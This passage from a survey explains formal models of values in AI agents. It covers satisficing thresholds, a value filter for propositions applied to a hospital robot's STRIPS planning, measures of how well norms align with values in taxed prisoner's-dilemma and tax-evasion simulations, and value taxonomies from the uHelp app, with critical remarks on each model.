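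## Values as minimum levels to be reached

Methods that add up degrees of promotion always count more of a value as better than less, but people often want only enough of something. Someone who turns on the heating wants the room to be warm enough, and once it is, they have no reason to make it warmer. Several formal models represent this by giving each value a threshold, the minimum level that an agent accepts. Settling for an option because it is good enough, without looking for the best one, is called satisficing.

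### Minimum levels as goals

Tomasz Zurek's 2017 model uses thresholds as goals. Zurek and Mokkas build their numerical levels of promotion on this model. As they describe it, an abstract goal is a set of minimum levels, one for each value it covers. A material goal is an action, performed in a particular state, that reaches all of these levels. A practical goal is the material goal that the agent decides to pursue, and an agent can have only one practical goal at a time.

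In their example, John is thirsty and in a bar. His abstract goal sets a minimum for happiness and another for frugality:

| Option | Happiness | Frugality |
|---|---|---|
| stay thirsty | too low | enough |
| drink one lager | enough | enough |
| drink two lagers | enough | too low |

Only one lager reaches both levels, so that is what John should order.

The model was meant to let devices set their own goals. Most planning systems need a user to specify a desired state, such as having a pint of lager. John's minimum levels aren't tied to lager, so they would still apply in a bar that sold only cider. An agent with an abstract goal can therefore make decisions in situations its designer did not foresee, provided it can work out how far each option promotes each value.

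Thresholds can also determine when an agent acts. John has a reason to act because his happiness is below its minimum. If his happiness and frugality were both already high enough, this goal would give him no reason to change anything. *Simulations with Values* (Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) uses thresholds in a similar way. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) explains that in both this model and Zurek's, thresholds on the satisfaction of values can motivate an agent's decisions. Both models also draw on Schwartz's theory of values. Heidari and colleagues use Schwartz's own list and focus on how the values relate to one another, while Zurek leaves the list open and focuses on how the agent decides.

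Sometimes an agent wants as much as possible of one value and only enough of the others. Zurek calls this an abstract unreachable goal, and the value to maximise is its key value. If happiness were John's key value, he would still order one lager, because two cost too much. The two kinds of goal lead to different choices when several options are acceptable. In a numerical version of the example, half a litre of lager promotes John's happiness to 0.5 and half a litre of stout to 0.6. Suppose his minimum is 0.5 and he can afford either. With an ordinary abstract goal he may order either, but with happiness as the key value he should order the stout.

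Fixed thresholds rule out some sensible compromises. If two lagers cost a penny more than John's minimum for frugality allows, no amount of extra happiness can make up for it. Zurek and Mokkas suggest that a threshold could depend on the levels of other values, so that an agent would accept a small loss in one for a large gain in another. They leave the details to future work.

### The value filter

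Zurek's model applies thresholds to whole options, while Wyner and colleagues use a method called value-based formal reasoning to apply them to the separate propositions that describe a state. The method grew out of an interest in motivated reasoning, people's tendency to select the information that suits their values.

An agent first gives each value v a weight, written here as L(v). It also gives each proposition p a weight under each value, written as W(v, p). The weights come from an ordered scale, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 3. The filter then keeps the propositions that are good enough under every value:

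Acceptable propositions = {p : for every value v, it is not the case that W(v, p) < L(v)}

Wyner and colleagues illustrate the two weights with coffee. Someone who gives taste a low weight will drink good or bad coffee, while someone who gives it a high weight will reject bad coffee. A higher L(v) is thus a stricter standard that fewer propositions meet.

Either weight can also be "?", meaning indeterminate or irrelevant. Any comparison with "?" is false, so W(v, p) < L(v) is false and the proposition passes. If the condition were W(v, p) ≥ L(v), it would fail. This default is convenient because most propositions have nothing to do with most values. It is also risky because a proposition passes if nobody has considered how it affects safety.

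Wyner and colleagues interpret L(v) as the importance of the value. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek (2024), in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, interpret it as a limit, the lowest acceptable weight. This describes its role better, because a value's importance doesn't determine how strict its limit is. For example, a parent may care far more about safety than tidiness, but accept a reasonably safe playground and insist on a spotless kitchen. A high limit also doesn't give a value priority over others, because a proposition is excluded if it falls below the limit for any value.

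*Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* (Zurek and Wyner, 2022) describes an early version of the method, in which propositions that go against a value have negative weights. In one example, an agent has a limit of –2 for a value and accepts a proposition whose weight for that value is –1. A limit can therefore represent how much harm an agent tolerates as well as how much good it demands.

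The main example in the 2024 paper has two values, Q and P, and four propositions. The paper keeps the propositions abstract, but they could describe a robot cart that delivers medicine in a hospital, with convenience as Q and safety as P. The limits are 1 for Q and 2 for P:

| Proposition | Weight under Q (limit 1) | Weight under P (limit 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1: the fire door is open | 2 | 1 | fails |
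| p2: the cart has a full battery | 2 | 2 | passes |
| p3: the cart has collected the medicine | 3 | 2 | passes |
| p4: the patient has the medicine | 1 | 3 | passes |

(The paper's text describes Q as the value with the higher requirement, but its calculations use the limits given here.)

The open door exceeds the limit for convenience, but this can't compensate for falling short on safety. Exceeding the safety limit also gives p4 no advantage. The filter compares each weight only with the limit for the same value, so nobody has to decide how much convenience is worth a given amount of safety.

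Agents can disagree because they have different limits or because they assess a proposition differently. In an example from Wallner and colleagues, one agent has limits of 2 and 1 for two values and gives a proposition weights of 3 and 2, so it accepts the proposition. Another agent has limits of 1 and 3 and gives the same proposition a weight of 2 under both values, so it rejects the proposition because the second weight is below its limit. Two agents can also accept the same proposition for different reasons, without needing to know each other's weights.

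An argument's acceptability is distinct from its truth. Wallner and colleagues mention the argument that we should kill half of humanity to avoid overpopulation. Someone could agree that this would prevent overpopulation and still reject the argument as illegitimate. Likewise, the fire door may be open when the cart sets out.

### Filtering a robot's plans

Wyner and colleagues use the filter to restrict STRIPS, a planning method from 1971 that searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. A designer describes each action by what must be true beforehand, what must be false beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. None of the actions in their example requires anything to be false. In the hospital version, the actions are:

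| Action | Must be true | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1: collect the medicine and close the fire door | p1, p2 | p3 | p1 |
| O2: collect the medicine | p2 | p3 | nothing |
| O3: deliver the medicine | p3 | p4 | nothing |
| O3′: deliver the medicine and open the fire door | p3 | p1, p4 | nothing |

At the start, the door is open and the battery is full. The goal is for the patient to have the medicine.

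The restricted planner may use an action only if everything the action makes true passes the filter. This excludes O3′, because it makes p1 true. Two plans remain: O1 followed by O3, and O2 followed by O3. Wyner and colleagues wrote a small Prolog program that finds these two plans, and it finds the same two when O3′ is added to its list of actions. The goal must also consist of acceptable propositions. But the filter doesn't choose the goal, so, unlike John's thresholds, it gives the agent no reason to act.

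The plan that begins with O2 leaves the fire door open. Under the inertia assumption in STRIPS, whatever is true stays true unless an action changes it. Neither O2 nor O3 closes the door, so p1 remains true even though the agent finds it unacceptable.

Under a stricter rule from Wyner and colleagues, an action that requires an unacceptable proposition to be true beforehand must make that proposition false. This would exclude a version of O1 that left the door open. However, O2 doesn't require the door to be open, so the rule doesn't affect it and the door can stay open. A designer could instead require in the goal that p1 be false, and every successful plan would then have to include O1. Wyner and colleagues call it "liberal" to ignore unacceptable propositions that were already true and "totalitarian" to remove them all.

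### A consequentialism of good enough

In consequentialist theories, whether an action is right depends on its consequences. Many of these theories require people to bring about the best consequences they can, which critics consider too demanding. Satisficing consequentialism answers this objection by permitting any action whose consequences are good enough. Wyner and colleagues regard their planner as a formal version of this view. They also call it pluralistic, because it has several values that do not reduce to a single value such as happiness; act-based, because it evaluates the consequences of single acts; and preferential, because each agent seeks to satisfy its own value preferences.

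A drawback of being preferential is that an agent with a very low limit for other people's safety could open every fire door in the building. Wyner and colleagues state explicitly that they are proposing only a way to define which actions are acceptable given an agent's values, not a moral machine.

The planner is also less consequentialist than it seems. If the cart performs O2 and then O3′, the final state is the same as after O2 and O3: the patient has the medicine and the door is open, as it was all along. Yet the filter permits O3 and forbids O3′, so it does not judge plans by their resulting states alone. It in effect distinguishes between bringing about something bad and letting it continue, a distinction that many consequentialists reject.

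Judging propositions one at a time can also miss facts that are harmful only in combination. Two medicines may each be safe for a patient who should never take both. If "the patient has taken medicine 1" and "the patient has taken medicine 2" each pass the filter, a plan that makes both true also passes. A designer could add a proposition for the combination, but would have to know about the danger in advance. Wyner and colleagues, however, count judging propositions separately as an advantage over promotion labels, which apply to a move between whole states and don't show what about the new state matters. They also object that labels cannot record when a value has reached a sufficient level.

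### Several acceptable plans, or none

The filter uses the weights only to sort the propositions, so the planner cannot rank the plans that remain. It treats the plan that closes the fire door and the one that leaves it open as equally permissible. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between executable actions to future work.

A committed satisficer might accept that an agent can take either of two plans if both are good enough. This is plausible for the taste of coffee, where a person may not care about differences above a certain level, but less plausible for safety. If two routes of equal length both meet the safety limit, almost any hospital would want its cart to take the safer one.

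Zurek and Mokkas treat the minimum levels as constraints in an optimisation problem, so an agent can keep its thresholds and still choose between acceptable options. Among the options that satisfy the constraints, the agent picks the one that most promotes the key value or, if there is no key value, the one with the highest combined level. But the agent is then maximising again, and the combined level requires numbers that can be compared across values, which filtering by thresholds alone does not.

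Choosing what to do is harder when every plan fails. If the only way to the patient is through the fire door, which the cart cannot close behind it, then O3 is impossible and O3′ is the only way to deliver the medicine. The planner therefore finds no acceptable plan, and it gives this result whether the open door misses the safety limit by one step or by ten. Doing nothing always passes, even if the patient urgently needs the medicine, because it makes no new proposition true. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might sometimes have to perform a "suboptimal" action that isn't wholly compatible with its values, but they leave open whether the values it aims to achieve could justify this.

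*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) calls this kind of situation a moral conflict. An agent in such a conflict can "temporarily forget" some of its values until it can satisfy the rest. This alone doesn't help the agent choose a plan, because for any plan it could forget the values that the plan violates. The paper therefore looks for minimal ways of forgetting. Roughly, a qualitatively minimal way forgets no value unnecessarily, and a quantitatively minimal way forgets as few values as possible. If delivering the medicine violates only safety, and waiting violates both health and punctuality, the quantitative criterion favours delivery. But there can be several minimal solutions. If waiting violated only health, the two plans would tie, and the number of forgotten values would not show whether leaving a fire door open is worse than leaving a patient without medicine.

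Morgan and Wyner (2026), in *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, extend value-based reasoning with preferences that rank actions with respect to the agent's goal. They also discuss ways to resolve conflicts in which no single action respects all the agent's values.

### Looser filters

In 2022, Zurek and Wyner described the filter as very strict and promised more lenient definitions. The 2024 paper on planning repeats the promise and proposes a family of planners with different settings for goals and actions, each associated with a different philosophical theory of value.

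Wyner and Zurek later proposed a more flexible model, for agents that have to agree on something, in *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions* (2025). They arrange sets of values in a lattice, which orders the sets by which contains which, and associate each set with a set of propositions. An agent can then trade propositions associated with less important values for ones associated with more important values.

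The hospital example gives an idea of how such a structure works. With two values there are four sets:

| Values the agent insists on | Acceptable propositions |
|---|---|
| convenience and safety | p2, p3, p4 |
| safety only | p2, p3, p4 |
| convenience only | p1, p2, p3, p4 |
| neither | p1, p2, p3, p4 |

Everything that meets the agent's safety limit also meets its convenience limit, so giving up convenience would not let it agree to anything more. To agree to an open fire door, it would have to give up safety, the value with the higher limit. The top row is the strict filter, and the other rows are possible concessions. Agents can use such concessions to agree on propositions while still disagreeing about values.

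Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) loosen the filter differently in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*. They want a robot in a shared home to act in ways it could justify to everyone affected, an idea they take from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. On Scanlon's view, an action is permissible if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

In the model by Wallner and colleagues, each agent constructs arguments from the propositions that pass its own filter, and the group accepts only the arguments that every agent accepts. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider this too conservative for moral decisions. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paintwork, the pedestrian has a very strong reason for swerving and the owner has a weak one against it. Requiring unanimity could leave the group supporting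 neither action.

Their version applies the filter separately to each combination of a proposition, a value and an agent. Each combination that meets the agent's limit becomes a possible reason for or against the action, so a proposition that falls short under one value can still provide a reason under another. In the planner, a proposition below the limit is unacceptable, whereas here it is too minor to count as a reason. The weights of the remaining reasons then determine whether those for or against the action prevail.

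In their example, a robot knows that one member of a household has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it has to decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. All the limits are 2, so a reason counts only if its weight is at least 2. The information has a weight of 3 for the smoker's privacy, which is a reason to keep quiet, and a weight of 2 for the partner's autonomy, because knowing would help the partner make better-informed choices. It has a weight of only 1 for the partner's privacy, so that doesn't count. The smoker's privacy outweighs the partner's autonomy, so the robot should not tell.

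The method compares reasons one by one instead of adding them up, because in Scanlon's theory many small complaints cannot outweigh one serious one. Five people with reasons of weight 2 would therefore still lose to the smoker. If the strongest reasons on each side had equal weights, they would defeat each other and the robot would have no verdict. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also point out that agents could manipulate the outcome through the weights they report. For instance, the smoker's partner could win by giving autonomy a weight of 4.

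## Values as preferences over states and as taxonomies of concepts

In most of the models so far, a value is little more than a name with marks, degrees or weights attached. The program reasons with these but has no record of what fairness or safety consists of. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* that earlier work treats values as labels on actions or states instead of as part of an agent's reasoning. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona have proposed two ways to give values more content. One defines a value as a preference over states of the world, and the other as a network that leads from an abstract idea to conditions a program can check.

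### Preferences over states

In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues start from a transition system with states, actions and transitions. For each agent and each value v, a function Prf takes two states, s and s′, and returns a number between –1 and 1. A positive number means the agent prefers s′ to s with respect to v, a negative number means the opposite, and 0 means the agent is indifferent. For example, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both earn the same to one in which women earn less.

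This function is close to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's δ, but it returns a number instead of a sign and can compare any two states, even if no action leads from one to the other. The preference must depend on properties relevant to the value. For equality between men and women, these might include equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Sierra and colleagues do not specify how to turn such properties into a number.

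A norm changes the transitions. In a world without taxes, receiving your salary leads to a state in which you have the whole salary. Under a 20 percent income tax, the same action leads to a state in which you have only 80 percent of it. The transition system that results from applying a norm is a normative world. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths in this world:

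Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σ_d Prf(state before step d of p, state after step d of p) / Σₚ length(p)

Here p runs over the paths and d over the steps of each path. A positive score means the norm tends to lead to preferred states. The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their scores, a definition that *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also uses. There are usually too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample of fixed-length paths.

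The 2018 model of norm selection took as given how much a norm promotes a value, whereas this formula calculates it from what happens under the norm. Serramia and colleagues note that the literature often uses such degrees without defining them mathematically, and they single out this proposal as an exception.

### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues illustrate the formula with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, α and β, each choose to cooperate or defect. The state records how much each player has gained in total. There are three possible tax norms, which leave the players with these gains from each round:

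| Outcome | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 6 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| one defects | 9 for the defector, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| both defect | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each |

One way to define equality is to measure a state's inequality as the difference between the two totals, divided by the larger total. The preference for s′ over s is then the inequality of s minus the inequality of s′.

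Suppose both players have 6 and play one untaxed round. There are four paths, each with a single step:

- Both cooperate and have 12 each. Inequality stays at 0, so the preference is 0.
- Only α defects and has 15, while β has 6. Inequality rises to 9/15 = 0.6, so the preference is –0.6.
- Only β defects, and the preference is again –0.6.
- Both defect and have 9 each, so the preference is 0.

With no tax, the alignment is –1.2 / 4 = –0.3. Under the incremental tax, a lone defector ends up with 10 and the other player with 6, so inequality rises only to 0.4 and the alignment is –0.8 / 4 = –0.2. The incremental tax is therefore better aligned with equality by 0.1.

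Both scores are negative because the players start out equal and can only become less equal. The formula measures how much the states improve, not how good they are. A norm that kept an equal society equal would score 0, while one that made a very unequal society slightly less unequal would score above 0.

Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. When one player always made the same move and the other moved at random, the incremental tax aligned best with this preference. The flat tax did no better than no tax, presumably because it takes the same proportion of every gain and so hardly changes relative inequality. When both players moved at random, the three norms tied.

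They also tried three other ways in which α might understand equality. For the same untaxed round, with both players starting at 6, the four formulas give α these preferences:

| Outcome | Equality alone | Equality, unless α loses by it | α's gain, unless equality falls | α's gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| only β defects | –0.6 | 0 | –0.3 | 0 |
| only α defects | –0.6 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
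| both defect | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The numbers for "α's gain, unless equality falls" do not fit that description, because the preference is 0.3 when only α defects, even though equality falls. The formula compares the two players' proportional gains, so it rewards α for getting ahead. The last formula ignores equality, but Sierra and colleagues list it as a possible meaning of the value. Their definition allows this because it places hardly any restrictions on which preferences can represent which value, and a program that uses the formula cannot check whether it matches its name.

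### Problems with the average

If a preference is the difference between two states' scores, as it is for equality alone, the scores of the intermediate states cancel out when the preferences along a path are averaged. Suppose only α defects in the first round and only β defects in the second. Their totals go from 6 each to 15 for α and 6 for β, and then to 15 each. The preferences are –0.6 and 0.6, which average 0, the same as if both players had cooperated twice. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the variance could matter too, since people may prefer steady improvement to ups and downs.

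With other preferences, the scores for a move and its reverse don't cancel, which can be worse. For example, under "equality, unless α loses by it", a move from totals of 6 for α and 15 for β to 12 each scores 0.5, but the reverse move scores only –0.2. Totals can't fall in this game, but if they could, going back and forth between these two states would produce a positive alignment even though nothing had improved. The definition would prevent this if it required the reverse move to have a preference of the same size and opposite sign, but it doesn't.

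A more serious problem is that the average treats all transitions as equally likely. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and suggest giving less weight to improbable paths when the probabilities are known. The simplification matters especially for them because they assume that norms work through incentives. If a fine made theft rarer, the average would still count thefts as often as before. The incremental tax has the related fault of removing the reward for mutual cooperation, since it leaves two cooperators with 3 each, the same as they would get if they both defected. This has no effect on players who move at random, but it could greatly affect players who think about their choices.

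### Searching for the best tax rates

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses alignment to design norms. Each norm has adjustable parameters, and a program searches for the settings that give the highest alignment. The paper also simplifies the definitions of value and alignment. A value is a function that grades single states from –1 to 1, and a norm system's alignment is the expected grade of a path's final state. If all paths start in the same state and have the same length, this ranks norms in the same order as averaging the differences between successive states' grades, because the intermediate grades cancel out.

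Their simulated society closely resembles that of Riad and colleagues, again with 200 agents in five wealth groups. The agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100, and ten of them always try to evade tax. The taxes go into a common fund, which grows by 5 percent at every step before the agents get it back. Four norms set the tax rates, the groups' shares of the fund, the chance of catching an evader and the fine.

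The two values are equality and fairness. The grade for equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1. The grade for fairness is twice the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group, minus 1, so it is highest when all ten evaders are in that group. Montes and Sierra also define a combined grade, which is the product of the two, except that it is made negative when both are negative.

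A genetic algorithm, which is a kind of evolutionary algorithm, searched for the best settings. It judged each candidate by 500 simulated runs of ten steps. In the results, tax rates and shares of the fund run from the poorest group to the richest, in percent:

| Goal of the search | Tax rates | Shares of the fund | Chance of being caught | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
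| equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 | –0.28 |
| fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| combined grade | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| highest minimum | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 | 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality bring everyone's wealth close together but let most evaders become the richest members of society. The norms for fairness prevent this by heavily taxing the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tend to end up, and giving the largest share to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest taxpayers. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so evaders who fall into it stay there. The norms for fairness do not catch many more evaders than the norms for equality, or fine them more.

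This is a strange kind of fairness, because there are only ten evaders and so at least 30 of the 40 people in the poorest group are honest. Montes and Sierra note that these norms impoverish many law-abiding citizens. The search doesn't penalize this, because the grade for fairness depends only on where the evaders end up. A designer who used this method for real policies would need to check the resulting norms against what people mean by fairness, and probably revise the formula several times.

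The agents' behaviour is also fixed. Evaders try to evade however large the fine is, so fines can take money from them without deterring them. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how agents make decisions, but they leave decision-making out to keep the example simple.

### Which norms deserve the credit

To find out how much each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's gains among its members. (Despite its name, it has nothing to do with values such as fairness.) The calculation goes as follows:

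1. Start from a baseline in which no norm has any effect: no taxes, no fines, no detection of evaders and equal shares of an empty fund.
2. Introduce the four norms one at a time, and record how much the alignment changes with each.
3. Repeat this for all 24 possible orders. A norm's Shapley value is the average change it makes.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
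| shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column refers to the norms that the search found for that goal. Montes and Sierra prove that the Shapley values add up to the improvement over the baseline. For equality, the baseline scores 0.34 and the best norms 0.95, and the four numbers do add up to the difference, 0.61. (For the combined grade they should add up to 0.88 but come to 0.83, a gap too large for rounding to explain.)

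Taxes may still matter to the combined goal even though tax rates have a Shapley value of 0.00, because a norm's average contribution can be zero when it helps alongside some norms and does harm alongside others. Montes and Sierra prove that a norm with a Shapley value of zero is superfluous if adding a norm never lowers the alignment, whichever others are in force. They checked all three norm systems, and only the one for equality met this condition.

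Shapley values are useful here because the norms interact. Serramia and colleagues add up separate scores, which cannot capture these interactions. Simulating the norms together captures them, and Shapley values then divide the credit among the norms. This requires more computation, because the number of combinations to simulate doubles with each additional norm.

Montes and Sierra also measure how well one norm system serves several values. They call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system's alignment with each value is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree –0.28 under the norms for equality, and to degree 0.60 under the norms for fairness. The last search maximised the minimum alignment, and so this degree, and reached 0.74.

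Montes and Sierra admit that this is only slightly better than the 0.71 that the norms for the combined grade achieve. It raises equality by 0.03 but lowers fairness by 0.14, so it is preferable only if the worse-served value matters much more than the other. It also divides society into one group with wealth above 50 and another, which includes all the evaders, with wealth below 50.

### Values as taxonomies

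Before any of these searches can begin, somebody has to choose a formula for each value. This isn't easy even for income inequality, for which Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, lists the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index as just a few of the available measures. Osman and d'Inverno propose a structure that keeps the different meanings of a value together. A value taxonomy, V = (N, E, I), has three parts:

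- N is a set of nodes. Label nodes stand for abstract concepts, such as fairness or reciprocity, and property nodes for conditions that a program can check.
- E is a set of arrows, each leading from a more general concept to a more specific one.
- I gives each node an importance, or marks its importance as undefined.

The taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph, so following the arrows never leads back to where you started. A concept can fall under several others, so the graph need not be a tree. For example, equal treatment is a more specific form of both social justice and equality. Property nodes always come at the end of a branch. They can describe actions as well as outcomes, so a taxonomy could include the rule that lying is never acceptable. Sierra and colleagues' preferences compare only states, so they cannot express such a rule directly.

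The importance of a concept must be consistent with that of its more specific versions. Osman and d'Inverno call this coherence, and define it as the requirement that a parent's importance be an aggregation of its children's. They want the aggregation to have three properties:

- Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
- Idempotence: if all the children have the same importance, so does the parent.
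- Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

A parent is therefore never more important than its most important child, or less important than its least important one. Suppose two children have importances of 0.2 and 0.8. Raising the first to 0.8 cannot lower the parent's importance, by monotonicity, and would make it exactly 0.8, by idempotence, so it was at most 0.8 before. The same reasoning gives the lower bound. Osman and d'Inverno conclude that the aggregation should be some kind of average. They use the ordinary mean in their example, but leave the choice to whoever implements the model.

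Taking the mean of the children's importances can make a value seem much less important just because the community has described it more fully. If fairness has one child, with an importance of 0.9, fairness also gets 0.9. If the community then records another, minor aspect of fairness, with an importance of 0.1, the mean falls to 0.5. Taking the highest of the children's importances would leave fairness at 0.9, and also satisfies all three conditions.

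### Fairness in two communities

The main example comes from uHelp, the app on which single mothers and a community that supports older people understood fairness differently. A taxonomy can include both balanced give and take and an even division of work under fairness, with three properties to make them checkable:

- p1: a member's requests for help are in proportion to their offers of help
- p2: a member's requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose them to help
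- p3: the tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers, within a set tolerance

Osman and d'Inverno imagine that p2 came first and caused a problem. Some members kept volunteering, but nobody chose them, so the app stopped them from asking for help. Adding p1 solves this by counting offers instead. (Their formula for p1 is the wrong way round, since it requires more requests than offers. An earlier paper, Osman and d’Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a more sensible condition: members may ask for help at most 1.25 times as often as they have given it.)

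Each community keeps the same nodes but assigns its own importances:

| Property | Community for older people | Single mothers, after a revision |
|---|---|---|
| p1 (offers) | 0 | 0.8 |
| p2 (times chosen) | 0 | 0 |
| p3 (even workload) | 0.9 | 0.7 |

At first, the single mothers' taxonomy had no branch for the division of work. That branch was added to the general taxonomy because the other community needed it, and the single mothers then decided they liked it too. Setting a property's importance to 0 makes it irrelevant in one context but keeps it available in others. A property's importance in a particular context is also independent of its importance in general, so reciprocity might matter a lot to uHelp as a whole but very little to volunteers who help older people. Schwartz's values transcend specific situations, whereas Osman and d'Inverno expect a value's meaning to change, though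 not often.

### Scoring a community

The alignment of a community's behaviour with a taxonomy depends on how far it satisfies each property, which Osman and d'Inverno write as sd(p). They leave the exact way of combining these numbers open, and use this formula as an example:

Alignment = Σₚ I(p) · sd(p) / number of properties

Suppose a community satisfies p1 to a degree of 0.5 and p3 to a degree of 0.9, and p1 has an importance of 1 and p3 has an importance of 0.5. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 / 2 = 0.475.

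Osman and d'Inverno describe this as a weighted average, but a weighted average normally divides by the total weight, which is 1.5 here and would give 0.63. An example that is not from their paper shows why the difference matters. If the community adds a third property with an importance of 0.1 and satisfies it fully, the alignment becomes (0.95 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.35. The score falls by about a quarter, even though the community meets one more of its standards and does just as well on the others. Dividing by the total weight would instead raise the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

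A property with an importance of 0 can still affect the score. The score of 0.475 leaves out p2, which is such a property, and including it lowers the score to 0.95 / 3 = 0.32. By definition, a taxonomy for a particular context contains all the nodes of the general one. Osman and d'Inverno describe removing the irrelevant nodes as an optional step that makes the diagram easier to read, but doing so can change the score.

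The formula also makes it hard to compare communities, because a community that fully satisfies all its properties scores the average importance of those properties. That score is 0.9 for the community that supports older people and 0.75 for the single mothers' community.

Dividing by the total weight would solve these problems if all the importances were positive. However, Osman and d'Inverno allow negative importances for things a community opposes, so the weights could add up to 0. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values would avoid this. These are faults of the example formula, and a designer can replace it without changing the taxonomy.

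The labels don't affect the score, since the formula uses only the properties and their importances. Osman and d'Inverno anticipate the objection that a machine therefore needs only the properties. They reply that the taxonomy helps people discuss what a value means, especially when a new community arrives with a different view. This seems right, because a list of properties alone would show that one community checks p1 and another p3, but not that both are trying to be fair.

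### Who supplies the content

A taxonomy takes a lot of work to build. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract concepts, and they expect engineers to write the properties. In *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, they doubt that ordinary users could specify the importance of every node. They suggest that an AI system could learn a draft from people's behaviour, and that people could then approve or reject parts of it.

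Osman describes a project of this kind with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The doctors read cases that describe an action and the patient's condition before and after it. For each of four values (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), they mark whether the action promotes it, demotes it or leaves it unaffected. An evolutionary algorithm will then look for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers. The doctors supply only these labels, which are fairly easy to give, and the program works out the numbers. The study was still under way when Osman described it, so that description doesn't show how well such formulas would predict the doctors' judgements of new cases.

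Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, agree that abstract values need concrete definitions, but note that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same value. For example, one person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, while another opposes it because pollution harms the community. A taxonomy could place both jobs and clean air under the same label, but someone would still have to decide how important each is. Tzeng and Dignum also stress that some values tend to conflict, as achievement and benevolence may. The arrows in a taxonomy cannot represent such conflicts because they lead only from general concepts to specific ones.

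Definitions can also go out of date. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues argue in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026) that any match between a group's values and its norms is temporary, because members come and go and both values and norms change. With a taxonomy, a community could update the importances and recalculate the scores of its existing norms.

This would require combining the two approaches, which complement each other. Sierra and colleagues do not specify how a preference depends on the properties of states, and a taxonomy can provide those properties and their importances. Osman and d'Inverno do not specify how to predict whether a group will satisfy a property, but they suggest that in a system with norms, one could examine the states the norms lead to. Suppose a new uHelp rule limits how many tasks a volunteer can take on each month, and this raises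 the satisfaction of p3 from 0.5 to 0.7. If the preference is the change in satisfaction multiplied by the importance, the rule scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the community that supports older people, which gives p3 an importance of 0.9, and 0 for a community that gives p3 an importance of 0.

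## What is lost when a value is only promoted or demoted

In the uHelp example, a promotion label would be + whether the satisfaction of p3 rose from 0.5 to 0.7 or only to 0.51. Critics of labels object to several losses of information like this one. Defenders accept some of these objections and have tried to answer others by adding to the model.

### Options with the same labels

If two options have the same label for every value, any rule that uses only the labels and a ranking of the values must treat the options alike, whatever the ranking. To distinguish them, an agent needs other information, such as whether a loss is certain or merely possible.

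The two duties to clean up litter fail this test. Both promote civility and demote timeliness, so they have the same labels. If civility ranks first, either duty is better than no norm, and if timeliness ranks first, either is worse. In both cases, the regulator can't tell which of the two to enact. Argumentation doesn't help, because the arguments for the two duties rest on the same value and each defeats the other. Serramia and colleagues calculate degrees that do separate the duties, scoring the narrower one 0.3 and the wider one 0.

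Labels can also fail to show whether a norm is worth having. If people thought it slightly less praiseworthy to clean up all visible litter (0.9 instead of 1), the labels would stay the same, but the wider duty's score would fall from 0 to 0.45 × 2 – 1 = –0.1, and the regulator should prefer no norm.

However, degrees alone don't settle the choice. The scores assume that civility counts twice as much as timeliness. If it counted six times as much, the wider duty would score higher, 2 to 1.9. Without weights, the degrees show only that the wider duty is better for civility and worse for timeliness, which is still more than the labels show.

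### The size of an effect

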